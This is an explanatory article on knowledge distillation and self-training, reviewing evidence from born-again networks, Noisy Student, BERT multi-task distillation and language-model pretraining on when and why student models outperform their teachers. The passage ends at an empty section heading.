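# When student models outperform their teachers: the evidence from distillation and self-training

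## What it means for a student model to beat its teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly for compression, training a small network to imitate and replace a large one that is accurate but slow and expensive to run. Students sometimes score higher than their teachers, even though a model trained to imitate another might be expected to match it at best. The reported cases now range from image classifiers to language models that act as agents.

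The simplest example is a classifier, which takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives each possible answer a probability. Engineers usually train one by collecting examples labelled with the right answer, which comes from a person or a measurement, and adjusting the classifier's weights in small steps so that the labelled answer gets more probability. The label for a photograph of a car gives "car" a probability of 1 and every other answer 0.

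Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student on the teacher's whole probability distribution, now usually called a soft label. They argued that the small probabilities carry information. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and a student trained on both probabilities learns something about which classes resemble each other. But these probabilities can be too small to affect training. A handwritten 2 might have a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. Hinton and his colleagues therefore flattened the distribution by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 20, the 3 goes from a millionth of the 2's probability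 to about half of it, and the 7 from a billionth to a little over a third.

In 2006, according to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), Buciluă and colleagues compressed an ensemble of thousands of simple models into one shallow network that matched or beat it. The 2015 paper later gave the method its name and standard form, but in its experiments the student did not beat the teacher. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the large teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the labels alone, with no safeguard against overfitting. Training it to match the teacher's soft labels as well cut its errors to 74, slightly more than the teacher made.

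Self-training is a related method, older than distillation, for cases where labels are scarce. As Amini, Feofanov and colleagues describe it in *Self-Training* (2022), a classifier first trains on the few labelled examples available. It then predicts labels for unlabelled examples, and its most confident predictions join the training set as if they were true. A new classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. A label supplied by a model instead of a person is called a pseudo-label. It can be hard (the single top answer) or soft (the full probability distribution over answers). In self-training, the teacher is the previous version of the model or a separate, earlier model.

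### Why a perfect copy cannot win

Distillation needs a number for how badly the student matches the teacher, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy. Write tₖ for the probability that the teacher gives to class k, and sₖ for the student's. The imitation loss on one example is

L = −Σₖ tₖ ln sₖ

and training tries to make its average over all the examples as small as possible. With a true label in place of t, every term but one disappears and the loss is just −ln of the probability that the student gives to the right answer. That is the loss of ordinary training.

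Suppose there are three classes, and the teacher misreads a photograph of a truck as a car. The numbers below are invented.

| | Car | Truck | Carrot | Imitation loss | Loss on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | | |
| Student A, an exact copy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.824 | 1.050 |
| Student B, which gets it right | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.958 | 0.511 |

Student A repeats the teacher's mistake but has a lower imitation loss than Student B, which gets the answer right. Further training would therefore push Student B towards the wrong answer. The imitation loss cannot fall below 0.824, the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. At that minimum, the student's probabilities match the teacher's and training stops changing the student. This is because the gradient on each of the student's raw scores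 is proportional to sₖ − tₖ, the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which is now zero.

A student that minimised this loss perfectly on every input would give all the teacher's answers, including its mistakes, and get the same score. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) asked why their image classifier had beaten its teacher, when a student that copies its teacher exactly gets no further training signal. Amini and colleagues note a similar problem in self-training: if a classifier pseudo-labels all its unlabelled examples in one pass, the next classifier performs the same as the first. Stanton and colleagues say that in distillation between identical networks, the student can outperform the teacher only by failing to copy it.

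They also trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on only 200 MNIST digits, which gave a teacher with 84 to 86% accuracy. An identical student then trained on the teacher's outputs for the full MNIST training set and up to several hundred thousand further images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images and was no more accurate, beyond the variation between runs. With a bigger network and harder images, the student copied its teacher much less closely. It beat the teacher when the distillation set was small, and its lead shrank as more data brought their predictions closer together.

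Language models show a similar pattern. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) distilled models across a wide range of sizes. They found that students larger than their teachers predicted text better than the teachers did only when distillation text was limited. With enough text, the students' performance returned to the teacher's level. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found no significant correlation in mathematics between a distilled student's accuracy and how often it agreed with its teacher.

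Most ways of failing to match a good teacher make a student worse. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) divides the inputs into those where the student does better and those where the teacher does. The student outperforms the teacher overall if its advantage on the first group outweighs its deficit on the second. This nearly restates the question, but it suggests examining the two groups separately.

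In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on simulated household tasks by on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores them token by token. One student started with a success rate of 16.5%, compared with 68.9% for its much larger teacher. Its success rate rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as it continued to imitate the same teacher. At its peak, the student solved 57.4% of the tasks that the teacher usually failed and more than 90% of those that the teacher usually solved.

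Zhong and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a toy task that needs two correct decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83% of the time and so completes about 69% of the tasks. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it completes only about 10% of the tasks. Imitation pulls both figures towards 83%. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one declines, the student is good at both for a while, and its success rate reaches 82% before falling to the teacher's 69%. The imitation loss falls the whole time. Zhong and colleagues chose the two speeds to illustrate the point and did not fit them to data, but the example shows that a student can surpass its teacher under pure imitation, with no correct answers to train on, provided that it starts out better than the teacher at part of the task and training stops in time.

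### What the student may have that the teacher lacked

A student's win over its teacher is more surprising when the student is smaller, because it has less capacity. In recent work, such wins have often required more than plain imitation. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averages 76.11% on six benchmarks, several of them mathematics competitions, against 73.82% for a teacher with 30 billion. The same student stays below the teacher under ordinary on-policy distillation. Imitation alone was not enough in *Dr. OPD* (2026) either. It left small students well short of a larger teacher, and a small student surpassed the teacher only when training also took into account whether its answers were correct.

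Greater capacity can't explain why a student beats a teacher of the same size. This makes the results in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) puzzling, because its students beat teachers of identical design. A win is least surprising when the student is larger, since it can represent everything the teacher can and more, though the imitation loss still doesn't reward it for departing from the teacher's answers.

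A student can differ from its teacher in ways other than size, such as by seeing more data. Xie and colleagues trained their first teacher only on labelled images, while the students also had a pool drawn from about 300 million unlabelled images, with pseudo-labels from the teacher.

A student may also learn from correct labels. Many distillation runs minimise a weighted sum, (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss on true labels plus λ times the imitation loss, so the student is purely an imitator only at λ = 1. Hinton and colleagues found it useful to keep a small true-label term, because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly and "erring in the direction of the correct answer" helps. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, describe the pure imitator's attitude as "whatever my teacher could not do, I will not do", and use λ to fall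 back on ordinary learning where that attitude would do harm. When a student with access to true labels beats its teacher, the labels may account for some of the improvement.

A student may also beat its teacher because it had better pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned strong language models on labels from much weaker ones. They point out that the students in the born-again and Noisy Student experiments started from random weights but had true labels to learn from. Their own students had no true labels for the task but had been pretrained on large amounts of text. The weak teacher's labels may therefore only need to indicate which of the student's existing abilities the task calls for, an effect known as elicitation, rather than teach it new ones.

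With privileged information, by contrast, the teacher has something extra. Lopez-Paz and colleagues give the example of a teacher that learns from an oncologist's written report on a biopsy, while the student gets only the image. The report won't be available when the student is in use, but the teacher's soft labels pass on some of what it contained. If teacher and student are copies of the same model and only the teacher sees the extra material, the student can end up better than that model was without the material, though not necessarily better than the teacher with it.

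### Better than what?

A claim that distillation "improved" a model can mean that the student outperforms its teacher, its own earlier version, or an identical model trained on correct labels. People switch between these meanings without saying so, even though a student can do better on one comparison and worse on another.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, provide an unusually clear case. They took image networks already trained on a very large collection, retrained only the final layer on a new dataset, and used the result as the teacher. They then trained two students of the same design, one on the teacher's outputs and one on the correct labels. Validation accuracy on three of their datasets, in per cent:

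| Dataset | Distilled student | Teacher | Same network trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 75.1 | 70.8 | 81.8 |
| Flowers | 41.4 | 86.6 | 35.8 |
| Cars | 73.8 | 55.0 | 70.2 |

On Food, the student beat its teacher by about four points, but training on the labels would have produced a much better model than distillation did. On Flowers, distillation was the better choice even though the student finished 45 points behind its teacher. On Cars, the student beat both its teacher and the network trained only on labels, but the teacher was weak enough that the label-trained network also beat it, by 15 points. Dataset size probably explains part of these differences. Flowers has about a thousand training images and Food has more than 75,000, and training on correct labels becomes harder to beat as the number of labels grows. Busbridge and colleagues found the same for language models,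 where ordinary training on real text overtakes distillation once the student has enough text or computing power.

Sometimes the student would outperform its teacher even without distillation. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model of 1.7 billion parameters with no teacher, and it averaged 40.1% across 15 benchmarks. One of the teachers they then tried on the same model was smaller, had been trained on less text and averaged 37.8%. Distillation from this teacher, mixed with ordinary training on text, still improved on the model trained alone by an average of 1.3% in relative terms. That gain is the teacher's contribution, but most of the student's lead over the teacher has nothing to do with distillation.

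For someone who wants to know what a model has learned to do, the relevant comparison is with the student's earlier state. The household-task student of Zhong and colleagues finished 57 points above where it started and about five points above its teacher. If it had finished two points below its teacher instead, it would still have gained about 50 points.

A legislature might want to forbid AI systems from improving AI systems while still allowing ordinary distillation. Distillation is routine in the industry (Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that use it), and Lu and Liu observe that the best available teacher for a new frontier model often comes from the previous generation and is smaller or trained with less computing power than its student. The law would therefore need to distinguish copying an ability from creating one. It could count distillation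 as growth in capability only if the student scores above its teacher, but that test uses only one of the three comparisons. It would count the Food student as growth, although training on labels would have produced a stronger model, and it would exclude a model that rose from 16% to 67% under a teacher that scored 69%.

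## Identical networks trained on the same data

A student's lead over its teacher is hard to interpret when the two differ in size, design or training data. When they share all three, the teacher is what the student would have become if trained on labels, apart from random differences in starting weights and the order of examples. On the Food photographs, a student beat its teacher but fell well short of the same network trained on labels. That cannot happen here, because the teacher is the label-trained network. If students consistently beat teachers that match them in these ways, neither new data nor extra capacity can be the reason.

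### The born-again procedure

Furlanello and colleagues first trained a network on labelled images until it stopped improving. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, on the same images and schedule, with the first network's probabilities as its targets. They used these probabilities without raising the temperature. The second network could then teach a third, and so on, and they could average the predictions of several generations to form an ensemble.

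The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small colour photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Wide-ResNet and DenseNet are families of image networks, and the numbers in a network's name describe its depth and width. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 teacher | CIFAR-10 student | CIFAR-100 teacher | CIFAR-100 student |
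|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 0.38 | 6.69 | 6.64 | 30.05 | 29.43 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 1.48 | 5.06 | 4.86 | 25.32 | 24.38 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 9.16 | 4.13 | 4.03 | 20.88 | 20.93 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 36 | 3.77 | 3.86 | 19.08 | 18.25 |
| DenseNet-112-33 | 6.3 | 3.84 | 3.61 | 18.25 | 16.95 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 16.1 | 3.81 | 3.50 | 17.69 | 16.69 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 22.4 | 3.48 | 3.49 | 17.16 | 16.36 |
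| DenseNet-80-120 | 50.4 | 3.37 | 3.54 | 16.87 | 16.00 |

On CIFAR-100, seven of the eight students beat their teachers, and the four DenseNets did so by 0.8 to 1.3 points. The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller, averaging 0.08 points over all eight students, or about eight test images. Three students, including the largest network in each family, did slightly worse than their teachers, although Furlanello and colleagues describe the students' errors on CIFAR-10 as systematically lower or equal.

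Chance alone could change a student's error by more than half a point. For each DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Furlanello and colleagues trained two students from the same teacher with different random seeds, and in one case the students' errors were 16.95% and 17.61%. All eight DenseNet students still beat their teachers by at least 0.6 points, so the CIFAR-100 gain looks real.

The DenseNet students in the CIFAR-100 column trained on the teacher's outputs alone. When Furlanello and colleagues added the true labels to the loss, the students still beat their teachers, but their errors were 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than without the labels. The students didn't need a separate source of correct answers because the teachers generally classified every CIFAR training image correctly. The teachers made their mistakes on test images, where the students were free to differ because they never trained on them.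 Cases like the misread truck, in which imitation pushes a student away from the right answer, therefore hardly arise in this kind of training.

This account fits their results with two language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. No model of this kind predicts every next word of its training text, so the teacher's outputs cannot replace the text. The students improved only when the loss also included the true next word. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, then fell from 80.05 to 76.97 in the smaller model and from 71.87 to 68.56 in the larger.

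Furlanello and colleagues also paired networks of different designs, and again a student could beat its teacher without beating the same network trained on labels. With the smallest Wide-ResNet as its teacher, a DenseNet-90-60 had an error of 24.93%, five points lower than the teacher's but seven points higher than that of the same DenseNet trained on labels. With the largest Wide-ResNet as its teacher, its error was 16.79%, lower than both the teacher's (19.08%) and the label-trained DenseNet's (17.69%). So a student can improve on label training even when its teacher is somewhat worse than the label-trained version of the student.

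Later generations brought smaller gains. Over three generations, the error of the smallest DenseNet fell from 17.61% to 17.22% and then 16.59%, but that of the DenseNet-90-60 went from 16.62% to 16.44% and back up to 16.72%. Averaging the generations' predictions helped more. Ensembles of two had an average error of 15.4% across the four designs, compared with about 16.5% for a single student, and adding a third member lowered the error by less than 0.1 percentage points. But ensembles usually beat their individual members however those members were trained, so this result should be compared with that of an ordinary ensemble.

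### What the wrong answers contribute

Hinton and his colleagues had argued that a teacher's small probabilities are useful because they show which classes resemble each other. Furlanello and colleagues considered a simpler possibility, that distillation might partly amount to training on the labels with less weight on the images where the teacher is less confident. For the correct class c, the gradient on the student's raw score is proportional to s_c − t_c in distillation and to s_c − 1 in ordinary training, where s and t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The two gradients are almost equal when the teacher is nearly certain of the correct class. When the teacher gives that class a probability of only 0.6, the gradient raising the student's score is weaker in distillation.

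To test this, they ran two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. One kept only the weighting. The student trained on the true labels, and each image in a batch counted in proportion to m, the highest probability in the teacher's output for that image:

loss = Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) × (−ln of the student's probability for the true label of image i)

In a batch of two images with m = 0.95 and m = 0.50, the first would get 66% of the weight and the second 34%.

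The other ablation kept the teacher's top probability in place and shuffled the rest among the other classes. A BMW's small chance of being a garbage truck might go to the carrot instead. The student still received a soft label, just as spread out as before, but the label no longer showed which classes are alike. These are the CIFAR-100 errors, in per cent:

| Network | Teacher | Student, full soft labels | Student, shuffled labels | Student, weighting only |
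|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |
| Average gain over teacher | | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Weighting alone improved two networks, left one unchanged and made the largest worse. The average gain of 0.11 points is well within the differences between random seeds. The effect may be small because a teacher that gets every training image right is probably confident about most of them, so the weights hardly vary.

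Shuffled labels helped all four networks, but less than half as much as the full soft labels. A softer target therefore seems useful even when its details are wrong, which suggests that it works partly as regularisation, by limiting overfitting. The remaining 0.6 points presumably come from the similarities between classes that Hinton and his colleagues had in mind. This split is only approximate because each entry comes from a single run.

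### Stronger teachers and fairer comparisons

A student can easily beat a badly trained teacher. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* that the CIFAR-10 teachers in three earlier self-distillation papers were only 80.5% to 93.65% accurate. Their own ResNet18, a fairly small network, reached 95.57% when trained on labels alone, which was higher than any student in those papers.

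They then distilled this network and another, VGG16, into students of the same design, with and without heavy augmentation (random alterations to the training images). All their students also trained on the true labels, for which they tried three different weights. The first student beat its teacher in 11 of the 12 settings, but only by 0.06 to 0.30 points, averaged over three runs. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where ResNet18 improved from 76.30% to 77.73% without augmentation and from 78.22% to 80.71% with it. Training the teacher better therefore did not remove the effect.

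When the process was repeated, the second-round student was worse in 9 of the 12 CIFAR-10 settings than the first-round student that taught it.

Pham and colleagues also trained the same networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that needs no teacher and steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. ResNet18 without augmentation reached 96.25% this way, against 95.84% for the best student, and first-round students did not beat this method in any setting. Pham and colleagues suggest that self-distillation works for the same reason, since their CIFAR students also ended up in flatter regions than their teachers. Their results on photographs of house numbers fit this explanation less well, because the first student beat its teacher by 0.7 points even though it was in a slightly sharper region by both of their measures.

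Pham and colleagues also compared a born-again ensemble on CIFAR-10 with one whose members were each trained separately on the labels. The separately trained ensemble did better at every size, though the gap narrowed as the born-again members relied more on labels and less on their teachers. The researchers found that each round of self-distillation brought the student's raw scores closer to its teacher's. This probably explains the result, because an ensemble gains most when its members make different mistakes. When several networks can be run, it is therefore better to train them independently. Self-distillation is more useful when only one can be deployed.

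A student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it exactly, but often copies it poorly. Stanton and colleagues attribute this largely to optimisation, because even on the training images the trained student does not match its teacher. They also found that the student's lead over its teacher shrinks as more data brings it closer to the teacher. We would expect this if a born-again student's lead depends on its freedom to differ from its teacher on images outside the training set.

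Born-again training has also had a careful test on language tasks. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, used BERT, a pretrained language model, on eight tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. They report the median of at least 20 runs for each method, because scores on some tasks varied by more than a point from run to run. The average scores were:

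| Training | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| One model per task, on labels | 84.0 |
| One model per task, distilled from the models above | 84.3 |
| One model for all tasks, on labels | 85.5 |
| One model for all tasks, distilled from another such model | 85.6 |
| One model for all tasks, distilled from the single-task models | 86.0 |

When teacher and student were trained on the same tasks, distillation added 0.3 points for single-task models and 0.1 for multi-task ones. The multi-task student in the last row beat its single-task teachers by two points, but distillation accounts for only half a point of that. The student would have gained the other 1.5 without distillation, nearly all of it on one task that has little data of its own and benefits from a larger dataset for a closely related task.

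To get that half point, Clark and colleagues needed a technique they call teacher annealing. They were concerned that pure imitation would hold the student to its teachers' level, so they changed the target during training:

target = λ × (teacher's prediction) + (1 − λ) × (true label)

Here λ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, so the student begins with pure imitation and ends with ordinary training on labels. The student scored 0.5 points lower with pure imitation throughout, which was no better than a multi-task model trained on labels, and 0.3 points lower with an even mixture of the two throughout. A second cycle of distillation, into new single-task models and then back into a multi-task one, brought no statistically significant gain.

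### Language-model pretraining

The networks above had a fixed set of examples and trained on them many times. Language models usually pretrain on so much text that they train on most of it only once, but developers may run short of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to pretrain when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

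In their version of self-distillation, a model with 300 million parameters trains on this text and then generates billions of tokens. A new model of the same design trains from scratch on a mixture of the real and generated text, so the student learns from samples of the teacher's writing without access to the teacher's probabilities. The table shows the loss on unseen text in nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token. The two students trained on the same total number of tokens.

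| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.71 |
| Student, equal parts real and generated text | 3.44 |
| Student, generated text only | 4.07 |

The student was much worse than its teacher when trained only on generated text. As with the Penn Treebank models, the gain depended on real text in the mixture. Lu and Liu similarly found that, in less extreme conditions, pure distillation was generally worse than a mixture of distillation and ordinary training.

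The student's lead of 0.27 nats over its teacher overstates the gain from self-distillation. Kim and colleagues had tuned the teacher for use in an ensemble, with more passes over the text and less regularisation than suits a model used alone. Their best 300-million-parameter model from ordinary training had a loss of 3.57, and self-distillation improved on that by about 0.13 nats. This is still far more than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.008.

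They also tried the better model as the teacher. Its student had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.43 for the best student of the worse teacher. The much better teacher made almost no difference to the student's loss, but the student's lead over its teacher fell from 0.28 nats to 0.13. Judging the two students only by their lead over their teachers would make them look very different, although they were about equally good.

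The gain required much more computation. An ordinary model of this size trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, counting all 16 passes over the real text. The best self-distilled student trained on 13.4 billion, three-quarters of them generated, and training the teacher and generating its text took further computation. Using the extra computation for more passes over the real text would not have kept helping, because beyond a certain point repetition made ordinary models worse. It could have been used to train an ensemble, and averaging three separately trained models did beat the self-distilled student, as in the image experiments. But running three models takes three times as much computation as running one.

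Busbridge and colleagues worked under nearly the opposite conditions. They had plenty of text and measured computing power instead. Their students learned only to match the teacher's probabilities, with no loss term for the true text, and they trained on different text from the teacher. The cases where a larger student overtook its teacher therefore isolate the effect of distillation less cleanly than the born-again design does. Busbridge and colleagues explain that a larger student loses its lead once it has enough distillation text because it can represent the teacher's function and eventually converges on it. They state that this does not explain how the student got ahead.

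They also asked whether distillation is worth its cost. Write F for the number of operations in one pass of a token through the model. Training costs about 3F per token, and running the teacher to get its probabilities costs F. If teacher and student have the same design and each trains on D tokens, their accounting gives

3FD (training the teacher) + FD (running it) + 3FD (training the student) = 7FD

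against 3FD for ordinary training. A single born-again generation thus costs 2.3 times as much as the model it tries to improve on. Busbridge and colleagues fitted formulas to their results and used them to compare the two methods at equal total cost. When the teacher's training counted towards the cost, ordinary training always gave the lower loss, except at very large budgets, where the two came out about the same. They think this was to be expected, since otherwise distillation would be a better way of fitting text than fitting it directly.

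This is consistent with the gain that Kim and colleagues found. Ordinary training wins at equal computing power because it can use the computation it saves to train on more text. When only 200 million tokens or 50,000 labelled photographs are available, it can't do that, and self-distillation can use spare computing power to produce a better model. Busbridge and colleagues found that if the teacher already exists, distillation takes less computation than ordinary training for most targets, though not for the strongest model possible at a given size. They suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, which is similar to the teacher annealing of Clark and colleagues.

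More recent work also suggests that distillation helps most when text is scarce. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 135 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens, with a teacher over 12 times its size. When all the text was new, distillation lowered the loss by 0.017 nats compared with ordinary training. When the text was 262 million tokens repeated 16 times, with stronger regularisation in both models to suit the repetition, distillation lowered the loss by about 0.06 nats. The result is not direct evidence about identical models, because the teacher had also learned from other text and could pass on information that the student's data lacked.

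### How large the gain is

Self-distillation usually improves accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet students made about 6% fewer mistakes than their teachers. Pham and colleagues' well-trained ResNet18 students made 6 to 11% fewer at their best settings, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The accuracy gain looks smaller on CIFAR-10 largely because the teachers make few mistakes on it to begin with.

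The same gains look larger when measured by the extra parameters or text needed to match them. The smallest DenseNet student, with an error of 16.95%, nearly matched a label-trained DenseNet with eight times as many parameters. Kim and colleagues estimate that their standard recipe would need about 2.3 times as much text to match the loss of their self-distilled language model. These multiples are large partly because adding parameters or text improves models slowly at this stage, so it takes a lot of either to produce a small gain.

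The improvement is real for users, since the student does better on examples that neither network has trained on. But everything it learned was already available in the original data, and ordinary training had failed to extract it. The procedure also seems limited in how much more it can extract. DenseNet errors stopped falling reliably after a few generations, the second-round students of Pham and colleagues were mostly worse than the first, and another cycle had no measurable effect on BERT. A developer who had each version of a model teach the next would gain little after the first round or two, unless something new were added to the training.

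## Self-training on unlabelled images

Self-distillation soon stops helping when every generation trains on the same examples. Unlabelled photographs are a cheap way to add something new. In 2019, Xie and colleagues used about 300 million of them to set a record on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that was then the standard test for image classifiers. Their method, Noisy Student, works as follows:

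1. Train a teacher on the labelled images.
2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled images and record its soft labels.
3. Train a student, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of images, adding random noise during training.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

The networks were EfficientNets, which range from B0, with 5 million parameters, to B7, with 66 million. Xie and colleagues added a larger one, L2, with 480 million. The unlabelled photographs came from JFT, a Google collection whose own labels they ignored. Many of these photographs fit no ImageNet class, so the researchers used a B0 trained on labelled images to assign each one a class, and discarded those it classified with a confidence of 0.3 or less. They kept at most 130,000 images per class, choosing those with the highest confidence scores, and duplicated images at random in classes that had fewer.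 This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct.

The student minimises the sum of two average losses:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, s(x̃ᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(tⱼ, s(ũⱼ))

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, s(·) is the student's output, yᵢ is the true label of labelled image xᵢ, and tⱼ is the teacher's soft label for unlabelled image uⱼ. The tildes mark noise, which affects the student but not the teacher that produced tⱼ. Some of the noise alters the image, for example by rotating it, shifting it or changing its colours. The rest alters the network by switching off random units (dropout) or skipping random layers (stochastic depth).

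### Why the teacher gets clean images and the student noisy ones

A student trained only to imitate its teacher stops learning once it copies the teacher exactly. If noise is added to the student's images, it can keep learning, because it has to match the teacher's answer to an easier version of each image. As an invented example, suppose the teacher gives a clear photograph of a truck a probability of 0.90 for "truck" and 0.10 for "car", but gives a tilted, darkened copy 0.50 for each. The student trains on the tilted copy with the label from the clear one. An exact copy of the teacher would have a loss of 0.693 on that image, above the minimum of 0.325, and the gradient would raise the probability of "truck". The student therefore learns to recognise trucks in conditions where the teacher can't.

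Dropout and stochastic depth have a similar effect. The teacher labels images with its whole network, which behaves roughly like an average of many partial networks. The student trains as one partial network at a time, so it learns to match a stronger model.

The alterations to the images also add knowledge that doesn't come from the teacher. Engineers chose them knowing, for example, that a tilted truck is still a truck. The alterations don't directly correct the teacher's mistakes on clear photographs, but under some conditions agreement between similar images can correct those too, as the later mathematics shows.

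To test the role of noise, Xie and colleagues removed it for the unlabelled images only, keeping it for the labelled ones so that the student would still have protection against overfitting them. Teacher and student were both B5 networks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent:

| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, labels only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
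| Student with all noise | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Student without image alterations | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Student without any noise | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Noise in the teacher as well | 83.7 | 84.4 |

When trained without noise, the student lost its lead over the teacher with the smaller pool but kept a lead of 0.3 points with the larger one, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the randomness of training. Adding noise to the teacher lowered the student's accuracy by 0.2 points with the smaller pool and 0.7 with the larger, as expected if the student benefits from the teacher having the easier task. The experiments on the two pools also altered the images to different degrees, so the gap between their results isn't due to the number of images alone.

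### Where the gain came from

The best earlier EfficientNet, B7, had an accuracy of 85.0%, and the final student reached 88.4%. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the difference to the larger network and 2.9 to their method. Their results for each round allow a finer split:

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B7 | Labels only | 85.0 |
| L2 | Labels only | 85.5 |
| L2 | First round, taught by B7 | 87.6 |
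| L2 | Second round, taught by the first L2 student | 88.1 |
| L2 | Third round, taught by the second L2 student | 88.4 |

The first round contributed 2.1 of the 2.9 points. The third round contributed 0.3, but it also doubled the number of unlabelled images per labelled image in each batch, from 14 to 28, so that gain may not have come from the new labels.

Xie and colleagues reported a gain of about 0.8 points when the teacher and student were the same size and there was only one round. Their detailed results for networks B0 to B7 show somewhat larger gains, of 0.8 to 1.4 points. B6 and B7 improved the most, with B7 rising from 85.0% to 86.4%.

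A larger student has a bigger lead over its teacher, but much of that lead comes from its size. With a B0 teacher that scored 77.3%, a B0 student reached 77.9%, a lead of 0.6 points, and a B1 student reached 79.5%, a lead of 2.2 points. A B1 trained only on labelled images scored 79.2%, so self-training improved B1 by just 0.3 points.

The eight smaller networks scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher when taught by the 88.4% network than when taught by teachers of their own size, but all still scored below it. B7 reached 86.9% this way, compared with 86.4% when its teacher scored 85.0%. Judging students by whether they beat their teachers would mean counting the 86.4% B7 as a gain in capability and dismissing the stronger B7 as a mere copy.

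Repeated rounds eventually stopped helping. Several rounds of B7 teaching B7 raised accuracy to 86.9%, and another round left it unchanged. A B7 student of the much better L2 teacher also reached only 86.9%, so the limit was probably the size of the network. L2 had more room to improve, but in some cases another round helped only when each batch contained more unlabelled images. One L2 teacher with 87.4% accuracy produced a student with the same accuracy when each batch had three unlabelled images per labelled one. With six, the student reached 87.9%.

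A fraction of the distinct images was enough to produce most of the gain. A B4 network improved from 83.2% to 84.0% with the full pool, and to 83.9% with a sixteenth of it, about 8 million images. With about 1 million, it reached 83.4%. Xie and colleagues note that larger networks may be able to use more images.

Small networks trained only on pseudo-labelled images scored 4 to 5 points lower than the same networks trained only on true labels, probably because the JFT photographs differ so much from ImageNet's. Training on both sets of images together gave the best results.

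### Robustness

The improvement was much larger on images chosen or altered to be difficult. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that earlier classifiers tended to get wrong. ImageNet-C adds blur, fog, snow and other corruptions to images. ImageNet-P makes small changes to an image and measures how often the classifier changes its answer. Scores on the last two are relative to those of AlexNet, an old network, and lower is better.

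| Test | Best earlier model | L2, labels only | L2, Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 61.0 | 49.6 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 45.7 | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P, flip rate | 27.8 | 23.7 | 12.2 |

The student beat the same network trained on labels by 34 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.9 on the ordinary test. Xie and colleagues had not aimed for robustness. Some of their image alterations resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but the label-trained network had trained with the same alterations, so these can't explain the difference by themselves. A student's measured gain can evidently depend a great deal on the test.

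### Separating images, size, computation and rounds

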